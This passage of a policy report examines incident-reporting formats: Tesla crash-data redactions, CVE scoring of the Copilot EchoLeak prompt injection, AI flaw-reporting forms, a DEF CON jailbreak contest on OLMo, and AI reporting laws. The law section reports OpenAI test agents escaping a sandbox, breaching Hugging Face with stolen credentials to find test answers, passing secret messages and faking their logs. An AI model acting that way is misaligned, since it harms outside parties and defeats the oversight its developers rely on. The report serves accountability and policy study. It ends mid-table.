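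Sometimes a field only refers readers to the narrative. In its filing for an October 2025 crash, Tesla listed the object the car hit as "Other, see Narrative" but withheld the narrative, as Electrek reported at the time. The only October crash among the 17 turned out to involve a trailer hitch sticking out into the street. NHTSA's charts leave out reports that list the type of automation as "Unknown, see Narrative", so a crash can also drop out of the totals when a company chooses to answer in text.

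### Matching redacted reports to known crashes

Even when Tesla withholds the narrative, the other fields can be enough to identify a crash. They include the city, month, vehicle, type of road, speed before the crash and time of day. Lambert converts the time to the local time zone, then looks for press reports of a fatal crash that matches the time, place and vehicle.

One match concerned a crash in Vineland, New Jersey, on 22 August 2026. A Tesla crossed the grass median of a highway and hit an SUV, killing the SUV's 68-year-old driver. The police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, and none of the press coverage mentioned driver assistance. But Tesla's report to NHTSA listed the system as "Verified Engaged", according to Lambert's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (2026).

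Removing the day from the date therefore did not hide the crash. The time was still given to the minute, which allows 1,440 possible values compared with at most 31 for the day, so few crashes in the same city and month would match it. NHTSA could make this kind of matching much harder by rounding the time to a six-hour period, though this would remove some detail about darkness and traffic.

In this case, though, the match helped accountability more than it harmed privacy. The press had already named the man who died. The match added that driver assistance had been in use, which his family would need to know before deciding whether to sue Tesla. The label "Verified Engaged" does not show that the system caused the crash, and the driver may have taken over in the last few seconds.

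Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two other fatal crashes, in which Teslas stopped in live freeway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them, and both Tesla drivers died. The reports list the speed as 0 mph and driver assistance as engaged. Six of the robotaxi reports also listed 0 mph, but those cars had an ordinary reason to stop. On a freeway, stopping may itself have been the failure, and the public fields do not show whether the system stopped the car, the driver braked or something broke.

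Researchers can still study broad patterns. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) uses 1,493 crashes of vehicles with automated driving engaged. Companies can withhold only three fields, so outsiders can make some similar counts. But they cannot compare versions of Tesla's driver assistance or find out whether a particular update reduced crashes.

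### The dispute over Tesla's narratives

The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the withheld information. Tesla opposed its release, arguing that competitors could use it to assess each version of Tesla's technology and perhaps count the crashes involving each one, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*.

In April 2026 a federal judge mostly agreed, ruling that the narratives and the hardware and software versions were confidential because disclosing them would harm Tesla's competitive position (Mealey's, *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records*, 2026). The judge found that NHTSA had not shown the same for data on whether a car was within its intended operating conditions.

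Tesla's argument is stronger for the version field than for the narrative. If NHTSA published the narrative but removed the version, a competitor would learn that a car had hit a pole but not which software version it was running. Other manufacturers publish their narratives, and Tesla released its robotaxi narratives shortly after the ruling. This suggests that Tesla could describe most crashes without revealing much, though it doesn't prove that disclosure would be harmless to the company.

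Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that some technical details may deserve protection, but that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential". In a letter, Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked why the agency allows Tesla's redactions when it appears to have the power to reject them (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The court's decision two months earlier would make a rejection harder to defend.

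NHTSA itself can read the narratives and request more data, as it did for eight incidents in March 2026. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) asked the agency to keep the marked material from the public. This tiered access lets NHTSA look for defects, but outsiders cannot tell whether the agency missed something. They face the same difficulty in Europe. Popa reports that the Dutch regulator approved Tesla's supervised self-driving system in April and sealed the safety review at Tesla's request.

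### Candid reports as evidence

Companies may also withhold incident reports because they fear lawsuits. In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) gives this as a reason companies have not contributed to a shared pool of incident data in the way he hoped they would when he founded the AI Incident Database (AIID).

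McGregor points out that a person suing for damages has to establish a harm, and an incident record documents one. A candid analysis of the cause may also show that the company was at fault. The company's lawyers therefore have a financial reason to discourage engineers from writing down exactly what went wrong, even though engineers have a safety reason to do so. He thinks the pressure against candid records is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

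McGregor bases this on his experience with the database and his conversations with companies and governments, rather than a survey. The explanation is plausible, but companies have other reasons for secrecy, such as competition, which Tesla cited. Some also disclose incidents despite the legal risk. Anthropic, for example, described the visa applications that its model submitted, although nobody has reported a harm from them that would justify a large damages claim.

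Replacing narratives with fixed fields would not remove the legal risk. According to Hoefer, a candid report is sensitive because it covers what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. A form could have a field for each of these. Three dates would be enough to show how late the Philadelphia police learned of the false tip. A narrative might contain a more damaging admission, but it would also let the company explain why detection took so long.

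McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could make a company's own products safer, but other developers would learn much less from it. After the visa case, for example, the requirement might be to block live websites during tests, without mentioning that the model had looked for a real form when the practice one failed to load. A court could also still order the company to hand over its logs, because privilege in US law generally protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the underlying facts.

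A legal duty to report can also give companies a reason not to investigate. Under NHTSA's order, a manufacturer has to report a crash only after receiving notice of it. Consumer Reports cites an investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the data collection to transmit crash data. It learned of one crash from social media two weeks later, and of the other from federal investigators after a month. There is no sign that Ford avoided the information on purpose, but a company that avoided it would have fewer crashes to report. Consumer Reports therefore wants the duty to cover any manufacturer with the technical ability to detect a crash.

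### Safe harbours

A safe harbour rule protects a company from certain legal consequences if it meets set conditions, such as reporting an incident promptly and honestly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends a pilot to encourage candid, early reports.

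The Institute for Security and Technology, however, argues that companies should be liable for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour. In its assessment of a proposed framework for frontier AI, it calls this liability a necessary backstop because the official evaluator could not block a model's release. If companies could escape liability by filing a report, they would have less reason to prevent the harm.

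How serious this objection is depends on what the safe harbour covers. Suppose a medical chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, and its developer reports the failure within three days. There are at least three possible forms of protection:

| Protection | Effect on the regulator | Effect on the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can use the report as evidence in court | It needs other evidence to impose a fine | Can sue, using logs and witnesses |
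| The regulator waives its fine | It cannot punish the failure | Can sue and use the report |
| The developer is immune from claims over the incident | None, unless the rule also bars fines | Loses the right to compensation |

The objection is strongest against full immunity, because the patient would lose a legal claim in exchange for the developer's candour. Protecting only the report is easier to defend, since the developer might never have written it without that protection. The rule would need to exclude logs and other existing records, or a company could shield damaging evidence by attaching it to a report.

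A federal rule creates a narrow safe harbour in aviation by stopping the Federal Aviation Administration from using reports to NASA's system in enforcement, unless they concern accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI would cover near misses and minor failures, and leave severe harm to the ordinary law. The comparison is imperfect because a pilot's mistake endangers the pilot as well as the passengers, whereas a software company mostly risks its money and reputation.

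GovAI would combine its pilot with independent investigations of serious incidents and rules requiring developers to preserve certain data. Investigators could then check a company's account against its records. IAPS also suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. This would not affect victims' rights, but someone would have to judge good faith without knowing which incidents a company had failed to report.

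Secrecy can prevent accountability even when victims keep all their legal rights, because they may not know that an AI system was involved. In the New Jersey crash, NHTSA withheld the narrative but not the field showing whether driver assistance was engaged. If it had withheld both, Lambert could not have connected the death to driver assistance. A safe harbour could protect a company's candid analysis of the cause while still requiring the company to tell the people affected that an AI system was in use.

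## Vulnerability and flaw disclosure formats

Since 1999, software companies have reported security weaknesses in a shared format, the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, even though they also worry about lawsuits and their reputations. Each record covers one vulnerability, whether or not anyone has exploited it, and gives it a unique number. Before CVE, two security products could use different names for the same weakness, so customers could not easily tell whether two warnings concerned the same problem.

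CVE Numbering Authorities, many of them software companies, assign CVE numbers and write the records. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports 48,171 records for 2025 and cites a forecast of 70,135 for 2026.

### A CVE record field by field

In June 2025 Microsoft published a record for EchoLeak, the email-based weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The table shows the record's main fields, as reproduced by GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database.

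| Field | Type of answer | Entry for Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Number in a fixed pattern | CVE-2025-32711 |
| Affected product | Name | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Affected version | Version number or range | "-" |
| Description | Prose | One sentence of 16 words |
| References | Links | Microsoft's advisory and the researchers' account |
| Weakness | Code from a list (CWE) | CWE-74, "injection" |
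| Severity | Eight fixed choices and a formula (CVSS) | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from a US government database |

The CVE Program's guide requires each CVE record to include an identifier, product, description and references. The program's technical specification also requires the version. Listing the weakness type and severity is optional.

Apart from a short title, the description is the only prose. It names the product and states that an attacker could obtain information over a network, but readers have to follow the links to learn what the email contained or how Microsoft fixed the problem. The record can be this short because its main purpose is to let companies automatically compare the products and versions on their computers with the list and find out which ones need an update. Copilot's missing version number did little harm, since the product runs on Microsoft's servers and customers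 had nothing to install. A tag on the record marks it as a hosted service.

The weakness code comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software vulnerable. CWE-74 covers software that passes text to another component without preventing that component from treating it as an instruction. In August 2025, the copy of the record held by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE (*CVE-2025-32711*, 2025), gave the narrower code CWE-77, for command injection. Anyone counting command injections would therefore have included the Copilot vulnerability in 2025 but not in late 2026, although the weakness was the same.

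### How the severity score works

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the scorer answers eight multiple-choice questions. Four concern how easily someone could exploit the weakness, and three concern the damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether someone can alter data) and availability. The last, called scope, is whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component.

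Microsoft scored the Copilot weakness at 9.3 ("critical"). The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, scored it at 7.5 ("high"). They gave the same four answers on ease of exploitation: an attacker could reach Copilot over a network, under no special conditions, with no privileges and with no action by a user. Each answer has a fixed value:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.9

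Both also rated the damage to confidentiality as high, which has a value of 0.56. NVD found no other damage and judged that the scope was unchanged, so its calculation was:

impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.6

score = 3.6 + 3.9 = 7.5

Microsoft also reported slight damage to integrity and a change of scope. A changed scope calls for a different impact formula, which gives 4.7, and multiplies the total by 1.08:

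score = 1.08 × (4.7 + 3.9) = 9.3

Changing only the answer to the scope question would raise NVD's score from 7.5 to 8.6, which accounts for most of the gap. That question is hard to answer for an assistant that reads a person's emails and files, because the boundary between the assistant and the other systems is unclear.

Even the answers Microsoft and NVD agreed on are debatable. Kumar and colleagues point out that the user did not have to click on the email but did have to be using Copilot. If NVD had counted using Copilot as a user action, its score would have fallen to 6.5, or "medium".

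Disagreements like this are common. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 07/08/2026* (2026) compares NIST's choices with those of VulDB, another organisation that scores vulnerabilities. They matched on 227 of 320 choices (70.9%). In one case, VulDB rated the damage to confidentiality as low, while NIST rated it as high because the description listed nothing that would limit the damage. A narrative that lacks detail can therefore make the fixed fields less consistent.

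### "Other" and "insufficient information" in the NVD

NIST adds weakness codes and severity scores to CVE records after they are published. According to the *2025 methodology* from MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the CWE catalogue, NIST usually picks from a simplified list of 130 weaknesses. It uses "NVD-CWE-Other" if nothing on the list fits, and "NVD-CWE-noinfo" if the record has too little information to decide. Having two residual codes is useful because a rise in "other" suggests a gap in the list, while a rise in "noinfo" suggests that people are writing poorer reports.

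Nobody appears to publish a current percentage for either label. The nearest figures come from CWE-CVE Benchmark's *Top25 2022, 2023 EDA*, which covers about 19,500 vulnerability-weakness pairings that MITRE used for its annual list of the most dangerous weaknesses. After a review of the codes, 7.4% were marked as having insufficient information and another 5.1% as "unsure". The records were a selected set, so the shares across the whole NVD may have been different.

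A current figure would also be a poor measure of misfit, because most new records now get no label from NIST. Risk Based Prioritization's *CWE Counts* shows that the two residual labels have become much rarer, while records with no weakness code rose sharply in 2024. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to process every record (Help Net Security, *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs*, 2026). It now gives priority to vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited and to those in software used by the federal government or in certain critical software. It marks the rest "Not Scheduled", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By Poleg's count in *Share of published vulnerabilities NVD has rated*, NIST had scored about an eighth of published vulnerabilities by August 2026, down from over 90% in early 2024.

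*How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026) used an AI classifier to check the codes NIST had assigned to 15,556 NVD records. The classifier's code matched NVD's exactly for 49.7% of them. In another 31.4%, the two codes overlapped or NVD's was defensible. NVD's code contradicted the evidence in 3.6%, and the classifier was wrong in the remaining 15.3%. After more than two decades of standardisation, the codes are often imprecise but seldom plainly wrong. However, the share of codes contradicting the evidence has grown from 1–3% for records from 2017–2018 to 3–6% for records from 2021–2026.

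Until 2025, if a weakness code was not among the 130 on the simplified list, MITRE replaced it with the nearest broader code. If there was no broader code, MITRE left the pairing of vulnerability and code out of its annual ranking. A new kind of weakness could therefore be missing from the ranking even if someone had coded it correctly.

### Where AI strains the format

Ordinary software usually fails the same way whenever someone repeats the same steps, but a language model may give a dangerous answer once and a harmless one the next time. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) lists this as a reason consistent assessment is difficult. If a model fails on one attempt in 200, an engineer who tries the reported prompt ten times has a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong and may close the report. A useful report would therefore state how many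 times the reporter tried the prompt and how often the model failed, but a CVE record does not require either number.

Identifying which product failed is also harder. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *FLARE-AI* that a developer needs to know the model and its version, where the user was, and how they reached the model, such as through a website or inside another company's product. Most of the 12 reporting forms they compared have a field only for the model's name, or leave the rest to an open text box.

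Security researchers normally keep a weakness secret until the vendor has a patch, but models can be difficult to fix. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a workshop report, questions whether this practice can work if the vendor cannot patch the model. A CVE record can still describe a fix to a model. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) cites a 2019 record of a Face ID flaw that Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple released no details, so outsiders could not see what had changed.

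The same paper considers whether a CVE number should be assigned to a flawed machine-learning algorithm or to each trained model. One number for the algorithm would avoid thousands of near-identical records, but customers would not know whether their own product was affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests a partial solution, in which a coordination centre tags each flaw report with the models concerned and developers subscribe to their own models' tags. This would help only if someone had tested the other models, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

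The severity scoring system CVSS 3.1 has no direct way to represent someone running up a company's AI bill or an agent stuck in a loop of tool calls. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) had to approximate such problems with the existing scoring options, so quite different problems received similar scores.

The format fits worst when there is no attacker. The volunteer-maintained AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) has a report on a model that rates text as positive or negative. Krawczyk and colleagues show that the model gave biased ratings to the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]", using India and Iraq as examples. A CVE record could name the model, describe the bias and link to the evidence. But the bias can do harm without anyone breaking into a system, and the model leaks no data, alters none and keeps running. If a scorer answered "none" to all three CVSS questions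 about damage, the formula would return a severity of 0, regardless of how many people the bias affected.

### Formats made for AI

AVID's taxonomy has three domains (security, ethics and performance) and six stages of development, from understanding the business problem to deployment. AVID lists the film example under ethics, with the subcategories "bias/discrimination" and "group fairness". Krawczyk and colleagues write that AVID does not currently cover deployment, but the film report is labelled with the deployment stage, so this exclusion is not strict.

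AVID's main weakness is that few people use it. In March 2026 it listed 40 vulnerabilities, all with ID numbers from 2022 or 2023, and ten reports, only two of them from 2025. Even a taxonomy with the right categories may reveal no trends if hardly anyone files reports.

MITRE runs a form for sharing AI incidents through ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Longpre and colleagues found that this form had the most fields of the 12 they compared. The table shows it alongside several others. "Kinds of information" is the number of topics that a form explicitly covers, such as severity or steps to reproduce the problem. CERT/CC is a long-standing centre that coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, and FLARE-AI is Longpre and colleagues' own form.

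| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information | Route to publication | Shares with other organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 | No | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | 11 | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's security form | 4 | 7 | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| AIID | 7 | 19 | 9 | Yes | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 | No | Yes |

The number of fields in a form is a poor guide to how many kinds of information it collects. OpenAI's form covers as many kinds as AVID's with about half the fields or fewer. MITRE's form is among the most thorough, but it has no process for publishing reports, so outside researchers may never see them.

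FLARE-AI builds on a 2025 proposal for AI flaw disclosure by Longpre and others. It accepts reports of any flaw, meaning any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. While designing FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who file reports wanted a short form with room to describe unfamiliar problems, while the companies and agencies that receive them wanted more detail and standard categories.

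The form is meant to suit both groups. Reporters indicate early on whether harm has already happened and whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw. Their answers determine which of four kinds of report they fill in, so someone reporting a biased model does not have to answer questions about attackers. Only six fields are compulsory. Many of the others combine a list of options with a text box, and reporters can answer "unknown". Reporters rate severity separately for individuals and for society, because a model's flattery may seem trivial in one conversation but be serious across millions.

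Some child-safety specialists suggested limiting reports about AI-generated child sexual abuse material to fixed fields, with no free text, because a report that included the material could itself break the law. FLARE-AI goes further by blocking these reports and directing people to the proper authorities.

The finished reports are machine-readable, and the reporter can send one report to several developers, databases and agencies at once, which addresses the problem of flaws shared by many models. But early questions can produce misleading labels. In the paper's sample report, a researcher has recovered confidential details of OpenAI's models by testing them, and the field for real-world harm is marked "true". The Agent Incident Registry, which separates demonstrated from realised harm, would probably count this as a demonstration. If reporters answer the question this loosely, databases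 will receive tests labelled as incidents.

Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, and this testing exposed confusing terms and missing "unknown" options.

### 200 flaw reports on OLMo

The largest public trial of AI flaw reporting described here took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

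The organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope. Participants therefore had to show that OLMo had violated its model card, the document describing the model's purpose and performance. The organisers had made the card's claims too ambitious so that there would be plenty of flaws to find. A panel judged whether each flaw was significant, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the documentation.

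The main dispute was over single failures. In ordinary security research, one working example usually proves that a weakness exists, so many participants submitted one prompt that had produced a harmful answer. The panel sent most submissions back at the first stage of review. The judges reasoned statistically. If a model card says that a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests, one harmful answer is consistent with that claim. But if a participant chooses 20 requests in advance and eight get through, the claim is very hard to believe, because a filter that really blocked 90% would let through eight or more in only about one in 2,400 such tests.

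One participant, a security engineer, was frustrated when the panel rejected his single examples. During the first day, the judges introduced a $50 prize for interesting single failures and kept the $500 prize for systematic ones. Participants then produced many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, so the judges stopped paying $50 for them at the end of that day. The engineer was frustrated again, but he later demonstrated more general failures and won $2,350 in all, almost a third of the money paid out. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the small early prizes.

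The judges also had to decide what counted as harmful. Some answers were dangerous only if the user had bad intentions, and some were illegal or offensive in one country but acceptable in another. A yes-or-no field for harm would have hidden these disagreements.

Even so, McGregor and colleagues wanted more structure. Participants had no way to mark each of the model's answers as safe or unsafe, so they described their judgements in the free-text part of the report. McGregor and colleagues say a field for these judgements would be the most powerful addition the organisers could make. The software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide failed attempts. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match the logged data.

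Participants could not tell from the logs how the system was set up. While reviewing reports, the judges discovered that OLMo's safety filter was more permissive than they had expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, but OLMo could still answer. A report naming only "OLMo" would have left this out, because the fault lay in the connection between the filter and the model.

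Another participant, a policy researcher, reported that OLMo's model card implied it was suitable for legal advice, but its advice was sometimes wrong or invented, even when nobody had attacked the model. The panel accepted the report and changed the card to rule out legal advice. This flaw would fit a CVE record badly because the affected version and the fixed version would be the same model.

McGregor and colleagues compare this to two AIID incidents in which lawyers submitted court documents citing cases that ChatGPT and Google's Bard had made up. They argue that the new wording makes responsible users substantially less likely to repeat these harms. That seems optimistic, because OLMo can still invent cases and the change helps only people who read and follow the model card.

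### Should safety incidents use security formats?

Some security specialists think the existing formats are adequate for AI. Participants in a meeting on government software supply chains, summarised in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), said that systems built on language models are still software, and that people who analyse them only as AI miss most of the problem. Minutes from the CVE Board partly support this view. They report that the programme's AI working group believes most problems arise in the applications built around models, and that it has drafted guidance on when such problems should get a CVE number. The record for the Copilot weakness, for example, could identify a product, a vendor and a type of mistake even though the score was uncertain.

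Security reporting also relies on established organizations and procedures. A researcher who finds a weakness can report it to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which knows how to contact several vendors and agree on a disclosure date. Anyone creating an entirely separate system for AI would have to rebuild these organizations and procedures.

Security channels often exclude the kinds of harm that AI incident databases record. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Only 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and 18% explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The policies concentrated on technical weaknesses, whereas most AI incidents involved unsafe content. A parent whose child received dangerous advice from a chatbot could find that the company's only formal reporting channel was for security vulnerabilities.

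McGregor, the AIID's founder, takes a position between the two. He argues that forcing security methods onto other kinds of incident, or product-safety methods onto security, causes friction and slows adoption. Yet he advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, because they already know how to collect security data and companies are less likely to resist. Companies fear lawsuits over records of harm, but information about an attack helps them defend themselves against the same attackers. Customers also sue companies over data breaches, however, so the contrast is less sharp than this suggests. McGregor adds that governments should label the data as AI security incidents, so that nobody mistakes it for a record of all AI harm.

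For this advice to work, governments need a clear boundary between security incidents and other AI incidents. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, McGregor separated security incidents, in which the AI system is the target, from misuse (intentional harm) and accidents (unintentional harm) (*The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, 2026). He would count misuse as a security incident if a company's hosted model had safeguards that should have blocked the request. The classification would then depend on the company's rules. If someone used two chatbots to write the same scam, and only one was supposed to block it, only that case would be a security incident, even though the victims suffered the same harm.

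Starting with security would also leave out a large share of known harm. Failures without an attacker make up 47% of the records of realised harm in the Agent Incident Registry, which is not a representative sample. McGregor himself points out that governments use AI extensively and so have their own reasons to collect accident reports.

One form can cover both incidents that involve bad intentions and those that don't. FLARE-AI separates them with an initial question about intentions and adds security fields only to the reports that need them. This solves the design problem, but a political problem remains because companies would still be giving the government written evidence of harm their products had caused. Under a security-only scheme, Anthropic might have had nothing to file about its model's visa applications, because they involved no attack.

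## Reporting forms in laws and official frameworks

A law that requires companies to report AI incidents has to define which incidents count. If an event falls outside the definition, companies don't have to fill in the form, however well designed it is. This happened in California in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service for fetching software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials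 to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, having reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the most powerful general-purpose models) to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines four categories of these incidents.

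| Category in SB 53 | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No death or injury |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Far below this level |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | Arguably a loss of control, but no injury |
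| A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Disputed |

The fourth category has an exception for tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. This exception is narrower than KQED reported when it said the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a controlled environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They think the breach arguably meets this part of the definition.

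They were less sure about deception, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. An investigation by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later found that the agents had. According to Mission Local, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

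The hardest condition to meet is materially higher catastrophic risk. The statute, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists evading a developer's control among the model behaviours that could lead to a catastrophe, which helps the case for reporting. But Arnold and Llerena consider a breach with limited financial harm and no injuries to be far short of mass casualties.

On 10 August a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold". METR and Redwood published their findings about two weeks later, so the official was judging a less complete account. A spokesperson later said that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

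Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that developers have to know too much before the duty to report applies. Developers may need weeks of investigation to establish whether an agent deceived them or whether the event reveals a greater risk, and one purpose of a report is to prompt that investigation. The objection is persuasive for the fourth category, but it matters less for the others because a death is usually easier to establish than an intention to deceive.

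GovAI notes that OpenAI notified the European authorities of the breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the breach was reportable under the EU's AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The breach was most likely reportable because the EU's reporting rules for the most powerful models explicitly cover serious cybersecurity breaches. Those rules might not cover agents that escaped onto the internet but harmed nobody.

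### Final texts and drafts

Few such laws existed until recently. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). The table is current as of early December 2026.

| Text | Status | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days after discovery |
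| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force, with a final but optional template | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Guidance and template published as drafts | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| OECD's 29 criteria | Voluntary | None |
| CSET's components | A proposal for a future law | None |

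The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) is the source for New York's effective date and 72-hour deadline. California has a shorter limit for emergencies. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

One of the two sets of EU rules covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a legal category for the most powerful models. The European Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents in these models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The template follows the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models. Filling it in is a way for a company to show that it has met its duty to report, which is legally binding. The Commission began enforcing that duty in August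 2026 (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

The other set covers high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or assisting in surgery. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November 2025. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it. The EU has also amended the AI Act through the AI Omnibus package. At least one related duty for high-risk systems, assessing their effects on fundamental rights, now applies only from 2 December 2027 (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It is less clear whether the reporting duty has moved to the same date.

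New York and Illinois have both adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the Hugging Face breach would raise the same doubts in all three states. An earlier version of New York's law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, as Sidhu and colleagues explain.

### The official forms side by side

SB 53 lists four items that California's reporting form must include. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, an article by the law firm act legal, lists nine for general-purpose models in the EU. The table combines the two lists, with the kind of answer for each item based on the wording of the requirement.

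| Item | Kind of answer | California | EU, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the incident happened | Date | Required | Start and end dates in the first report, with estimates allowed |
| Why the event qualifies | Open text | Required | Not listed |
| What happened | Open text | Required, as a "short and plain statement" | Chain of events in the first report |
| Whether internal use was involved | Yes or no | Required | Not listed |
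| Model involved | Name | Not listed | First report |
| Harm and people affected | Open text | Not listed | First report |
| Evidence of the model's role | Open text | Not listed | First report |
| The company's response | Open text | Not listed | First report |
| What authorities should do | Open text | Not listed | First report |
| Root cause | Open text | Not listed | Final report |
| Related patterns, such as near misses | Open text and numbers | Not listed | Final report |

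California's list of required fields, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, is mostly free text and omits the model's name, though the state can add fields because the law sets only a minimum. The field on internal use would fit the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was running the models inside the company. A regulator could have used that field to search for every incident of this kind, but the law's definition of a reportable incident excluded the breach, which is the clearest example.

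Writing about New York, Arnold and Llerena say existing state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. They compare this with what outsiders wanted to know about the breach, including how secure the test environment was, what prompts the agents received, whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before and how quickly it warned Hugging Face. A company could report all four items California requires without answering any of these questions.

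Neither list includes the date the company discovered the incident. California's 15-day limit starts on that date, so the state cannot tell from the four items whether a report is late. The missing date matters in Europe too. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reported that the Commission confirmed receiving a report on the takeover but would not say when it received it. The takeover's start date would not show how long OpenAI waited to report it after finding out.

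The other three forms are more structured. The comparison below draws on Sidhu and colleagues, who attribute the first column's fields to the EU template for general-purpose models. These fields more likely come from the draft for high-risk systems, because they include serial numbers and firmware versions, which suit a registered product better than a chatbot.

| Subject | EU draft, high-risk systems | OECD criteria | CSET components |
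|---|---|---|---|
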